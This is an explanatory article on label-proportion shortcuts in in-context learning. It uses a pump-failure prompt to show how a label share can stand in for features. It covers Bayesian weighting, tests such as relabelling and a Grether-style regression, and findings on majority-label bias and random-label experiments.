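# Label-proportion shortcuts in in-context learning

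## What a label-proportion shortcut is

In-context learning means performing a task from examples given in a prompt, without changing the model's weights. In a classification task, the prompt gives a language model a few labeled cases and then an unlabeled one, whose label the model predicts. The model can compare the new case with the labeled ones, or it can use a much cruder signal, the share of labeled cases that are positive. A label-proportion shortcut occurs when that share decides the prediction even though the features of the cases should.

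The shortcut does the most damage with rare events such as fraud or equipment failure. A fraud-detection prompt is of little use without some fraudulent examples, so fraud is often far more common in the prompt than in the real world. A model that follows the prompt's proportion will flag far too many cases as fraud.

### One prompt with eight examples

Suppose a factory's operators want to predict which pumps will fail within the next 30 days. The prompt describes eight pumps whose outcomes they already know, and then a ninth.

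| Pump | Age (years) | Vibration (mm/s) | Bearing temperature (°C) | Failed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7.1 | 88 | yes |
| B | 6 | 2.3 | 61 | no |
| C | 4 | 6.6 | 84 | yes |
| D | 11 | 2.8 | 66 | no |
| E | 12 | 7.4 | 91 | yes |
| F | 3 | 1.9 | 58 | no |
| G | 7 | 6.9 | 86 | yes |
| H | 10 | 2.6 | 63 | no |
| Query | 8 | 2.5 | 64 | ? |

The eight labelled pumps are the examples (also called demonstrations or shots), and the ninth is the query. The model assigns a probability to each permitted label as the next word of the text, and the more probable label is the prediction. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) shows the same arrangement with two short film reviews marked Negative and Positive and a third without a label. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) defines the prediction as the label *y* with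 the largest *P*(*y* | *x*, *C*), where *x* is the query and *C* is the context that holds the examples.

The label proportion is the share of examples with the positive label. Here it is 4/8, because four of the eight pumps failed. It depends only on *C*. The base rate is the share of all the factory's pumps that fail in a 30-day period, say 10%.

Feature-level comparison means judging the query by how its attributes match or differ from those of the positive and negative examples, which requires both *x* and *C*. The comparison is easy here because every pump that failed vibrated at 6.6 mm/s or more and ran at 84 degrees or hotter, while the query's readings fall among those of the four pumps that kept running. Age doesn't distinguish the groups, since both contain newer and older pumps. A person would answer "no" with some confidence. A model that only counted labels would put the chance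 of failure near 50%, for this pump and for any other pump shown after the same eight examples.

A researcher can change either the label or the features of an example without changing the other. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this with past refund and claim decisions in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*.

### Where the four out of eight came from

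What the 4/8 is worth depends on how someone chose the eight pumps.

If they drew the pumps at random from the factory's records, 4/8 estimates the base rate. Fei and colleagues build their prompts this way, sampling eight examples at random from a training set. But with only eight examples, the 95% confidence interval around 4/8 runs from about 16% to 84%. If the true base rate is 10%, a random draw of eight pumps will contain four or more failures only about once in 200 draws, so a prompt like the one above would almost certainly have been built some other way.

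One such way is to use retrieved neighbours, the examples that a search method ranks as most similar to a particular query. *Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) does this for rows of tables. It sums the squared differences between the standardised numbers in two rows, adds one for every category that does not match, and uses the square root of the total as the distance. The eight nearest rows go into the prompt. Pumps A, C, E and G would probably not be among the nearest rows for the query in the table, so imagine a different query, a pump that vibrates at 4.5 mm/s, between the two groups. Its eight neighbours all vibrate at between 4 and 5 mm/s, and four of them failed, so 4/8 is an estimate of the probability that this pump fails.

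*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) sets out the long-established theory behind that reading. The average label of the *k* nearest cases estimates the probability of a positive label given the query's features. A larger *k* averages away more noise but includes cases that are less similar to the query. When *k* is the size of the whole data set, the estimate is the average of all the labels and is the same for every query. So as *k* grows, the neighbours' label proportion gradually changes from an estimate for one pump to the failure rate across all the records.

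A neighbour vote is a prediction made only by counting the neighbours' labels, with or without extra weight for closer neighbours. It uses no language model. A related quantity, label consensus, is the share of neighbours that carry the most common label. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a 4–4 split has a consensus of 4/8 and a 7–1 split has a consensus of 7/8. The label proportion in the 7–1 split could be 7/8 or 1/8, depending on which label is counted.

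Someone may instead have picked four failures and four survivors on purpose. Then 4/8 reflects that choice and carries no information about the base rate or the query. The share would be the same in a factory where most pumps break within the month as in one where hardly any do. Any other share fixed in advance, balanced or not, is just as uninformative. Wang and colleagues also test a hybrid that takes eight label-balanced examples from the 32 nearest the query. The examples' features still come from the query's surroundings, but the balancing fixes their label counts.

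A list of labelled cases does not by itself show which of these procedures produced it. The prompt's author can state the procedure, as Wang and colleagues do by introducing their examples as the most similar training cases, ordered from most to least similar. Many prompts include no such statement.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule fixes how much weight the base rate and the features each deserve. In its odds form it is

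$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a base rate of 10% gives prior odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the query's features are among positives than among negatives. Bhat, in *Advanced Analysis Methods in High Energy Physics*, uses this ratio to separate rare particle collisions of interest from background.

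In a hypothetical factory with 200 pumps, 20 fail in a given month. Nine of the 20 failing pumps vibrate at between 4 and 5 mm/s, and so do 9 of the 180 sound ones. A reading in that range therefore occurs in 45% of failing pumps and 5% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. The prior odds of failure are 20 to 180, or 1/9, and multiplying them by 9 gives posterior odds of 1. A pump that vibrates at 4.5 mm/s therefore has a 50% chance of failure.

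The neighbours lead to the same number. Eighteen pumps vibrate at between 4 and 5 mm/s, nine of them failed, and a search that returns eight of the eighteen will on average return four failures. This is no coincidence. Bhat estimates the density of the query's features within a class as

$$\frac{K_c}{N_c V}$$

where $K_c$ is the number of members of the class inside a small region of volume $V$ around the query, and $N_c$ is the number of members of the class overall. The prior is $N_c/N$, the class's share of all the data. Multiply the two, divide by the overall density $K/(NV)$, and everything cancels except $K_c/K$, which is the class's share of the neighbours. With the pumps, 9/20 times 20/200, divided by 18/200, is 9/18. *Adaptive k-nearest neighbor classifier* (2024) gives the same account of why a neighbour vote works.

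The neighbours' label proportion is already a posterior, because it reflects both the base rate and the similarity evidence. Using it as a prior counts the similarity evidence twice. Suppose 10% of all pumps fail, but half of the pumps with vibration similar to this one's failed. The vibration has already raised the probability of failure from 10% to 50%, because the search used it to choose the neighbours. Someone might still start at 50% and adjust upward because the vibration is more typical of failing pumps than of sound ones. This multiplies odds of 1 by the same likelihood ratio of 9 again, and gives 90% instead of 50%.

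How much a language model can properly add to a neighbour vote depends on how much evidence the search left unused. Suppose the maintenance log shows that a pump got a new bearing last week, and the search did not use the log. The neighbours' 50% failure rate is then a good prior to update with that record. If, among pumps that vibrate like this one, a new bearing is five times as common in those that survive as in those that fail, the odds of failure fall from 1 to 1/5, a probability of about 17%. The model can also properly use differences between the query and its neighbours when the nearest cases are not very near.

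The neighbours' label proportion also reflects the prior in the records, which may differ from the prior in the world. If the factory keeps the record of every failure but of only one in nine sound pumps, its store holds 20 failures and 20 sound pumps. The region around 4.5 mm/s then holds nine failures and, on average, one sound pump. The neighbours' label proportion is now 90%, although the pump's chance of failure is still 50%.

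### The definition

A prediction is a label-proportion shortcut if it follows the label proportion when the proportion is uninformative, or when the features should outweigh it.

The label proportion is clearly uninformative when a set of examples is balanced by design. In a random sample, the proportion estimates the base rate, which should serve as the prior. Strong features should still outweigh it, and the query in the table has strong features. Readings like 2.5 mm/s and 64 degrees are more common among sound pumps than among failing ones, so the right probability of failure is below the base rate of 10%, and far below 50%.

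Shortcuts are harder to identify when the examples in the prompt are retrieved neighbours of the query. If the search has used all the available evidence, following the neighbours' label proportion is correct, and a model that does so is performing a neighbour vote with more compute, which is not a shortcut. A model takes the shortcut when its prediction ignores a relevant difference between the query and its neighbours.

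In this definition, a prediction "follows" the proportion if it would change when only the proportion changed. A single answer can't show this, because a "no" for the pump in the table could come from comparing vibration readings or from several sources unrelated to pumps. Telling these apart takes many predictions under altered prompts.

The harm from this shortcut can be measured by precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. If a model ignores the readings and flags half of the factory's 200 pumps because half of its examples failed, it will catch about 10 of the 20 pumps that go on to fail and raise about 90 false alarms. Its recall is 50% and its precision is 10%, which is the base rate and the same precision it would get by picking pumps at random.

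### "Shortcut" in machine learning

The wider use of the word "shortcut" owes much to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left. The network does well on new pictures with the same layout but falls to random guessing when the positions change, because it learned location rather than shape. Either rule solves the original test, so we can't determine from the test score which one the network learned.

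Another of their cases closely resembles the label-proportion shortcut. A pneumonia classifier could identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. It combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions while learning little about pneumonia itself, and it performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. In a label-proportion shortcut, the rate comes from the prompt, and the model relies on it instead of the content of the input it has to classify.

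The parallel with the X-ray classifier is incomplete because the classifier learned its rule in training, whereas a label proportion is in the prompt and can change from one query to the next while the weights stay fixed. Geirhos and colleagues also concede that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging. This judgment is less subjective for label proportions, because once it is clear how someone chose the examples, Bayes' rule determines how much weight the proportion should get.

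Song, Li and colleagues (2024) apply the term to prompts in their survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*. They distinguish instinctive shortcuts, which are preferences a model has regardless of the examples, from acquired shortcuts, which are patterns it picks up from the examples. They class a bias toward the more frequent label as an acquired shortcut, under the heading "group dynamics". Fei and colleagues had earlier put this bias under "context-label bias", along with the effects of example order and prompt template. Because the two classifications differ, it is easier to distinguish the phenomena by asking what change to the prompt would remove each one.

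### Other biases that look similar

Majority-label bias is the tendency to predict whichever label is most frequent in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues described it in GPT-3, a model from 2020, so their effect sizes are out of date, but their names for the effects are still used. When most of the four film-review examples in the prompt were positive, a small version of GPT-3 predicted "Positive" for far too many reviews in a balanced test set. It predicted "Negative" for far too many when most of the examples were negative.

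This tendency is broader than the label-proportion shortcut, and a model that shows it may still use the input's features. Zhao and colleagues found that the biases they studied typically amounted to a simple shift in the model's output probabilities. For one sentiment prompt, the model gave "Positive" too high a probability on nearly all reviews, but moving the cut-off from 50% to 68% yielded 94% accuracy. The model was still using the features to rank the reviews well, and only the threshold was off. A model that relies on a label-proportion shortcut has no such ranking to recover. The shortcut can also occur without a majority label. The pump prompt has four examples of each label, and a model can still follow that proportion and flag half the factory's pumps.

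Recency bias is a model's tendency to predict labels that appear near the end of the prompt. Reshuffling the examples exposes it, because this changes their order but not the label proportion. Order can outweigh the label counts. When Zhao and colleagues put three positive reviews before one negative review, nearly 90% of the predictions were negative. Across different orderings of four examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. In the pump prompt, the last example is labeled "no", which is also the right answer for the query, so a model could answer correctly through recency bias alone.

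Some preferences are for the label names themselves. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-3 predicted the class "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a test set with equal numbers of each, and they link this to how common the words are in pre-training text. This preference remains when the prompt has no examples and therefore no label proportion to follow. Fei and colleagues describe a variant that depends on the subject matter. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, random words from a collection of tweets for hate-speech detection. It assigned 95% probability to "hate" and 5% to "neutral", although the two classes were nearly equal in size. Random English words did not produce this bias. Judged only by its outputs, a model with this bias can look like one that assigns a very high base rate to a label.

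The "demonstration shortcut" is the bias whose name is most easily confused with the label-proportion shortcut. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) use the term for a model's reliance on the meanings it learned in pre-training for the examples' text, rather than on the relation between inputs and labels that the examples show. They asked GPT-J to classify a news item about video games, whose correct label was "technology". The model answered "business" after a set of examples with a lot of business language, and "sports" after a set with a lot about sport. Both sets had equal numbers of every label, in the same order. Over a balanced test set of 100 articles, the average probability of "business" was 0.34 after the business-themed examples and 0.25 after a set themed on world news. These shifts are modest and come from a single small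 model, but label counts cannot explain them, because the counts were the same in every set.

The demonstration shortcut relies on the wording of the examples, while the label-proportion shortcut relies on how many examples have each label. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tests the influence of prior meaning by inverting the labels, so that positive examples are labeled negative and vice versa. In the pump prompt, this would relabel the four failures as survivors and the four survivors as failures. That would reverse the relationship between inputs and labels but leave the label proportion at 4/8.

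## How predictions reveal reliance on label proportions

A researcher can check whether a model's predictions follow the label proportion without access to its weights, by altering the prompt and recording the probabilities the model assigns. Four comparisons are useful.

| What changes | What stays fixed | A model that only follows the proportion | A model that weighs the features |
|---|---|---|---|
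| The number of positive examples | The query and the total number of examples | Its prediction moves with the proportion | Its prediction may move too, but the level depends on the query |
| The query | All the examples | Its prediction stays the same | Its prediction moves with the query's features |
| Which examples carry the positive labels | The query, the examples' features and the number of positives | Its prediction stays the same | Its prediction moves toward the labels of the examples most like the query |
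| The predictor (model or neighbour vote) | The query and the examples | It gives the majority label, as an unweighted vote does | It departs from the vote where the features hold evidence that the vote misses |

Changing the number of positives is the easiest of these to run and also the easiest to misread.

### Changing the count and the query

Suppose someone draws eight pumps at random from a factory's records, and 1, 4 or 7 of them have failed. Two other pumps serve as queries. One rattles, and its readings are four times as likely among failing pumps as among sound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 4. The other is quiet and has a likelihood ratio of 1/4.

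A model that relies only on label proportions assigns both pumps the failure rate in the examples. A Bayesian model uses that rate as its prior and multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. With one failure in eight examples, the prior odds are 1/7, so a likelihood ratio of 4 for rattling gives the rattling pump failure odds of 4/7, a probability of about 36%.

| Failures among the examples | Proportion follower, either pump | Bayesian, rattling pump | Bayesian, quiet pump |
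|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 36% | 3% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 97% | 64% |

Comparing the two pumps within each row can reveal a shortcut, whereas a rising curve doesn't prove one because every column rises. At each count, the Bayesian gives the pumps very different probabilities, while the proportion follower gives them the same one. A model is taking the shortcut when its predictions no longer differ between queries at a fixed proportion.

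The distance between the two pumps shrinks at extreme proportions even for the Bayesian, from 60 percentage points at 4/8 to 33 at 1/8 and 7/8, so a smaller distance there does not by itself show reliance on proportions. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), the Bayesian's distance is the same at every proportion, log 16 or about 2.77. Yes-or-no answers are even less informative, because with a cut-off at 50% the Bayesian answers "no" for both pumps at 1/8 and "yes" for both at 7/8, just as the proportion follower does.

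This limits what some published designs can show. *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* (Gupta, Roychowdhury and colleagues, 2023) puts 50 yes-or-no questions with answers into each prompt and raises the share of "yes" from 0 to 100% in 11 settings. It scores the model's answers by F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 shows how much a lopsided prompt hurts performance, but a drop could come either from Bayesian use of a misleading prior or from answers that no longer depend on the questions. *BiasICL* (2025) applies the same kind of test to models that take images as input, measuring how sensitive they are to the frequency of positive labels in the prompt.

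A ranking measure is a more direct test. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Adding the same amount to every query's log-odds doesn't change AUROC. A model that followed only the label proportions would score 0.5, because it would tie every pair. With four film reviews as examples, in various label balances and orders, GPT2-XL's average AUROC typically exceeded 0.95, while its average F1 barely reached 0.8. So the prompt shifted the overall level of the predictions, but the model could still tell good reviews from bad ones. GPT2-XL is a very small and old model, and film reviews are easy to classify, so this result is mostly useful as a demonstration of the method. AUROC also misses partial shortcuts. If the distance between the two pumps fell from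 2.77 to 0.1, the ranking would still be perfect.

A model may fail to distinguish the queries because it hasn't learned what the features mean. If it hasn't learned whether rattling is bad, the likelihood ratio is effectively 1, and the label proportion is its best available prediction. Showing the model the same two pumps with no examples, or with a balanced set, tests for this. If it distinguishes them in that test but not after eight examples with seven failures, the label proportion has overridden what it has learned about the features.

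The Bayesian's curve rises only because a random sample gives information about the base rate. Suppose instead that the prompt states that 10% of pumps fail and that someone picked the examples to reach a set share of failures. The right answers are about 31% for the rattling pump and 3% for the quiet one at every count, so any rise is an error. This version is probably more informative for rare events.

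### Moving the labels

Another test swaps labels between examples while keeping the count of each label fixed. In the table of pumps A to H, the query vibrated at 2.5 mm/s and ran at 64 degrees. It is most similar to pump H, which survived, and least similar to pump E, which failed. Swapping the labels of H and E leaves the proportion of failures at 4/8, so a model that follows the proportion still predicts a 50% chance of failure. A model that compares features should predict a higher chance of failure than before, because the query's closest match is now labeled as failed.

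If the model's answers don't change, it may be following the label proportion, or it may be ignoring the labels and relying on what it learned about pumps in training. Changing the label counts distinguishes these explanations, because the answers would then change only if the model were following the proportion.

If a prediction changes when labels are moved among the examples without altering their proportions, the model is not relying on proportions alone. It may still be copying a label from a similar example rather than comparing features. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes this "copying effect", in which predictions lean heavily toward the labels of examples that closely resemble the query. When the prompt contained the query itself with a label, the model usually repeated that label, whether or not it was correct. A researcher can distinguish copying from comparison by keeping the closest example's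 label fixed and moving labels among the others.

Inverting every label in a balanced prompt is an extreme version of the same test. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, small models' predictions matched the inverted labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. Guessing between two labels would also match about half the time, though the paper treats these results as partly following the examples. It also stresses that no prediction matched both the true label and the inverted one, but none could have, because inversion makes the two opposites.

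This test is harder to run with true labels. Yao and colleagues compare past cases that are near-copies of a request with near-copies of a different request. The recorded decisions matter far more in the first set, but the two sets also differ in their facts and rules, so similarity to the request may not fully explain the gap.

### Comparing the model with a vote

A neighbour vote on the same examples shows what prediction the labels alone would give. Wang and colleagues use the same eight neighbours for a vote and for a language model's prompt. The vote weights each label by the inverse of its distance, while the model gets the features and labels but no distances.

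Predictions reveal reliance on label proportions mainly when the neighbours' labels are split, because nearly every method gives the same answer when they are unanimous. At 4–4, a model that follows the proportions gives each label 50% and can do no better than chance, so a model that does better must be using something else, such as the features or the order of the examples. Wang and colleagues list the nearest examples first, so order carries information about distance. At 5–3, a model that follows the proportions gives the majority label, so the test is whether a model departs from that label when it is wrong. They find that three of their four models beat the weighted vote at 4–4, but that the vote does better when five to seven of the eight neighbours agree.

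Comparing the model with both a similarity-weighted and an unweighted vote helps, because a model that agrees with the weighted vote where the two differ is at least using similarity. The comparison also has to be made case by case, since equally accurate predictors can behave differently. On a two-label task, two predictors that are each right 85% of the time disagree on 30% of the cases if they are never wrong on the same one.

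### A regression for the two weights

With enough queries and proportions, a regression can estimate how much weight a model gives to each source of information:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = a + b\,\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + c\,\log\Lambda + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat p$ is the model's probability of a positive label, $\pi$ is the label proportion, $\Lambda$ is the query's likelihood ratio, and $\varepsilon$ is what the other terms don't explain. The intercept $a$ measures any constant preference for one label.

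In the worked example, the proportion follower has $b=1$ and $c=0$, and the Bayesian has $b=1$ and $c=1$. A model that ignores the labels and uses the actual 10% failure rate of pumps has $b=0$, $c=1$ and $a=\log(1/9)$, about −2.2. The coefficient $c$ therefore identifies the shortcut, since a large $b$ shows only that the proportion influences the predictions. Estimating $c$ separately at each proportion is useful because a model might use the features after a balanced prompt but ignore them after a lopsided one, and a single average would hide that difference.

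Economists have long used this equation, usually called the Grether model, to study how people update their beliefs. In the standard reading, set out in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), a weight below 1 on the prior is base-rate neglect and a weight above 1 is overuse of the prior. A weight below 1 on the evidence is under-reaction, and a weight above 1 is over-reaction. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimates weights of 0.681 on the prior and 2.196 on the evidence in experimental data. If we ignore the intercept, someone with these weights who faced a 10% base rate and a likelihood ratio of 9 would put the chance of failure at about 97%, where Bayes' rule gives 50%. This is the opposite of a label-proportion shortcut, which gives the evidence too little weight.

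The small sample of eight examples is one of several things that complicate interpreting $b$ and $c$ for language models. A Bayesian who starts out thinking every failure rate equally likely would estimate the rate as 2/10 after one failure in eight examples and 8/10 after seven. These estimates are closer to zero on the log-odds scale than 1/8 and 7/8 are, so the regression would return $b\approx0.71$. A $b$ below 1 therefore doesn't have to mean that the model neglects the label proportions. Using these estimates also keeps the log-odds finite for a prompt with no positives, where the raw proportion gives minus infinity. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) uses the same starting assumption to calculate the correct answers for prompts with up to eight labelled words.

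A model's probabilities can also be too moderate or too extreme overall. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) accounts for this with a single factor that scales both the prior and the evidence. If the coefficients $b$ and $c$ are both 0.5, the model's probabilities are too moderate, but it balances the two sources correctly. The ratio of the coefficients is therefore often more informative than either alone.

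The target values are different for retrieved neighbours. Their label proportion already includes the evidence that the search used, so the correct weight is 0 on that evidence and 1 on anything the search left out. The result $b=1$, $c=0$ would mean a shortcut with random examples, but it can be exactly correct with neighbours. The likelihood ratio in the regression should then cover only the evidence that the search didn't use, such as the new bearing in the maintenance log.

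Finally, the researcher has to know the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$. This is easy in artificial tasks. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment in which a random device such as a die selects one of two bingo cages, and the subject sees balls drawn from it and guesses which cage it was. The device determines the prior, and the contents of the cages determine the likelihood ratio. For real pumps or payments, the researcher has to estimate the ratio, perhaps with a separate classifier fitted to many records. Errors in the estimate generally pull $c$ toward zero, which can make a model that uses the features properly look like it is taking the shortcut.

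Bayesian reasoning is the standard of comparison here, and models often fall short of it. Mu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did worse than people on the cage problem, while GPT-4o did slightly better than people and o1 came close to the optimum. The cage problem states its probabilities outright, though, unlike a list of labelled examples. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested a broader set of tasks and found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models came closer to following it. Violating Bayes' rule isn't in itself a label-proportion shortcut, since a model can err in many directions.

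### What can mislead these tests

Retrieved neighbours cause the most serious problem, because their label proportion correlates with the query's features. Most neighbours retrieved for a pump that vibrates at 7 mm/s will have failed, while most of those retrieved for one at 2.5 mm/s will have survived. A model that used only the query's vibration and ignored the labels would still give answers that rise with the label proportion. The regression can't cleanly separate the effects of two correlated quantities, and if the features are measured with noise, the coefficient on the proportion will include some of their effect. Changing only the labels, with the query and its neighbours held fixed, solves this problem.

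Replacing examples is a poor substitute for changing their labels, because new examples also bring new features. When Gupta and colleagues raise the share of "yes", they also change the questions in the prompt. *Beyond Performance* (2024) shows that, with eight examples, the bias of the models it tested depended strongly on which examples they got, while label imbalance had only a minor effect on most tasks unless it was extreme. In the approval decisions that Yao and colleagues studied, replacing correctly labelled denials with correctly labelled approvals raised approval by about 15 points. Changing only the recorded decisions raised it by about 42 points, because the facts of the replacement cases had lowered approval. Forcing a set of neighbours to have balanced labels has a similar flaw, since it replaces close examples with more distant ones.

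Relabelling avoids this but produces false labels, and a model that can detect them may change its predictions because of them. Since each method has a flaw, a reasonable compromise is to use both, with many different sets of examples at each proportion, and to trust a result more if the two agree.

Adding or deleting examples changes the total number of examples as well as the label proportions. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) reduces a label's frequency by deleting its last example, so a prompt with four examples is left with three. The total matters because more examples provide more evidence, though with diminishing returns in the model of *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025).

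Order is easier to control because the researcher can shuffle the examples and average the results. Among eight examples, one positive can go in only eight places, and four positives can be placed in 70 ways. Averaging over orders may still leave differences between prompts with the same number of positives. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) treats each example as an update to the model's prior over labels and measures how improbable each label was under the model's predictions before it appeared. Under this view, the same label could shift the prior differently depending on how unexpected it was.

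Label names also affect predictions. If a model prefers "yes" by a constant amount, the regression's intercept absorbs that preference. A more direct check is to use two neutral names, such as "group 1" and "group 2", and run the test again with their meanings swapped.

### The random-label experiments

A well-known paper, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022), seemed to show that the pairing of inputs and labels hardly matters. It tested six language models on up to 26 datasets, with two ways of scoring the answers for each model. The models were given 16 examples, with each label replaced by one drawn at random from the permitted labels. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

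This doesn't mean that the models were counting labels. A model that only followed the proportion would give the same prediction for every query after a given prompt, and these models did much better than that. Min and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned the tasks in training, and that the examples mainly conveyed the format, the possible labels and the kind of input text.

The label proportion did matter, however. Drawing labels uniformly pushes the proportion toward an equal split, even when the real data are lopsided. When Min and colleagues instead drew the random labels from their true distribution, the loss fell from 5.0 to 3.5 points for one model and from 1.9 to 1.3 for another. Roughly a third of an already small loss therefore seems to have come from the wrong proportion, and the rest from the broken pairing of inputs and labels.

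Later work found much larger effects. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) fitted a line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels, and found that accuracy fell by an average of 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. The figure varied by dataset, from slightly negative for some to as high as 0.815 for a hate-speech dataset. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) inverted the labels and found that larger models were better at following them, even though the inverted labels contradicted the words' ordinary meanings.

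*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) is the most relevant follow-up for label proportions because its random labels come from the training data, which preserves the label proportions on average and destroys only the pairing between inputs and labels. They also compared each model with a baseline that predicts the class frequencies, as a model relying only on label proportions would. Where a model beat that baseline with correct labels, random labels almost always made its probabilities significantly worse, so these models were clearly using more than the label counts. The largest model, LLaMa-2-70B, got worse on all nine tasks.

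Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues may have seen so little effect from random labels. Accuracy can stay the same while the probabilities get much worse, the effect grows beyond 16 examples, only one of the earlier models had more than 20 billion parameters, and some tasks were so hard for the models that there was little performance to lose. The general claim that models ignore the pairing of inputs and labels has not held up, though the original finding can still hold in narrow conditions. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) reports a setting with six examples in which random labels made no significant difference.

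### Why the model's explanation is weak evidence

Asking a model why it gave an answer, though simpler, may not reveal whether it followed the label proportions or compared features. Both kinds of model have the vibration readings in the prompt, and either could write that the query resembles the pumps that survived.

In the study by Yao and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash denied a refund request in all six tries when three similar past cases carried denials, and approved it in all six when the same cases carried approvals. In one approval, the model mentioned "similar past cases" and then argued that the complaint was valid grounds for a refund under one of the written rules. The complaint and the rule were also in the prompt when the model denied the request, so they can't explain the change. The mention of past cases is a useful hint, but it doesn't show whether their recorded decisions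 or their facts changed the model's decision.

Written reasoning is more useful when it contains checkable steps. Mu and colleagues read the models' answers to the cage problem and found that GPT-3.5 often left out the prior, while GPT-4 generally chose Bayes' rule and then made algebra mistakes. An error like that can explain a particular wrong number. A one-sentence reason for a refund has no such steps, and if the model writes it after the decision, it can't have influenced that decision.

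An explanation can still suggest what to test next. If a model's output gives low vibration as the reason for its answer, a researcher can raise the vibration in the query, keep the eight examples the same, and see whether the answer changes.

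## Changing the share of positive labels: text and medical images

Most published evidence on label proportions comes from experiments that fix the number of examples and vary how many are positive. Models usually predict positive more often when more of the examples are positive. A Bayesian would too, so the increase alone doesn't establish that a model is using a shortcut. The most useful of these experiments also show whether the model still used the features.

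### GPT-3 and four film reviews

Zhao and colleagues coined the term "majority-label bias" in 2021, after a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters mostly predicted the more common label among the four film reviews in its prompt.

A prompt with only one example is the extreme case, since one label has a 100% share. GPT-3 often did worse with one example than with none because it frequently repeated that example's label. On a task with 14 topics, its average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. GPT-3 also repeated answers when it had to complete facts. After four completed facts, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the previous four, although repeating was correct only 24.7% of the time.

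A Bayesian would also lean toward the more common label, but this should rarely change the prediction for a film review. If they started by considering every share of positive reviews equally likely, they would estimate the share at 5/6 after seeing four positive examples out of four, which gives prior odds of 5 to 1. The wording of a clearly negative review is far more than five times as common among negative reviews as among positive ones, so the prediction should still be "Negative". GPT-3's predictions probably shifted too much to be explained this way. But for at least one prompt, a higher cut-off for predicting "Positive" corrected most of the errors, so the reviews' features were still affecting the probabilities. GPT-3 seems to have used the label proportion as a prior and given it too much weight.

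### Fifty yes-or-no questions

In 2023, Gupta and colleagues studied how lopsided the labels in a prompt can get before performance suffers. Their 50-example prompts drew on BoolQ, a set of general-knowledge questions in which 62% of the answers are "yes". They left out the passage that BoolQ pairs with each question, so the models had to rely on what they already knew. They ran similar tests with 10 examples on RTE, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and with 28 examples on a three-label set of tweets about the conspiracy theory that 5G radiation causes COVID-19.

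Their main measure, the robustness boundary, is the percentage of label proportions at which a model's F1 is within 10% of its best F1. They tested five open models with and without an instruction describing the task.

| Model | BoolQ, without → with instruction | RTE, without → with | 5G tweets, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama-7B | 55% → 64% | 73% → 82% | 40% → 47% |
| OpenLlama-13B | 55% → 73% | 82% → 91% | 20% → 27% |
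| MPT-7B | 45% → 82% | 55% → 64% | 0% → 40% |
| MPT-30B | 64% → 82% | 91% → 100% | 20% → 47% |
| Falcon-40B | 55% → 91% | 73% → 100% | 33% → 53% |

The reported 0% can't be right under the paper's definition, because a model's best result always counts as within 10% of its best. The range is wide even without it, and the paper's headline figure of about 90% robustness describes only the best cases. Larger models generally did better, but the comparison mixes model families with different training, and MPT-7B with an instruction was more robust on BoolQ than the larger OpenLlama-13B.

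The instruction raised the boundary in every case. It mattered most at extreme proportions, where leaving it out lowered F1 by about 8% for the 7-billion-parameter models and about 28% for the two largest. This makes sense if the examples partly serve to specify the task, because they would then have less influence when an instruction already specifies it.

A high boundary doesn't show that a model uses the questions, though. A model that answered "yes" to everything would have an F1 of about 0.47 on BoolQ at every label proportion, and therefore a boundary of 100%. A model that always gave the prompt's majority label, and guessed when the prompt was balanced, would have a boundary of 6 out of 11, or 55%. Three of the five models had that same boundary without an instruction. Falcon-40B clearly did better than a model that followed the majority label, with an average F1 of 0.59 compared with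 about 0.36. But the two OpenLlama models averaged only 0.45 and 0.47, no better than answering "yes" every time.

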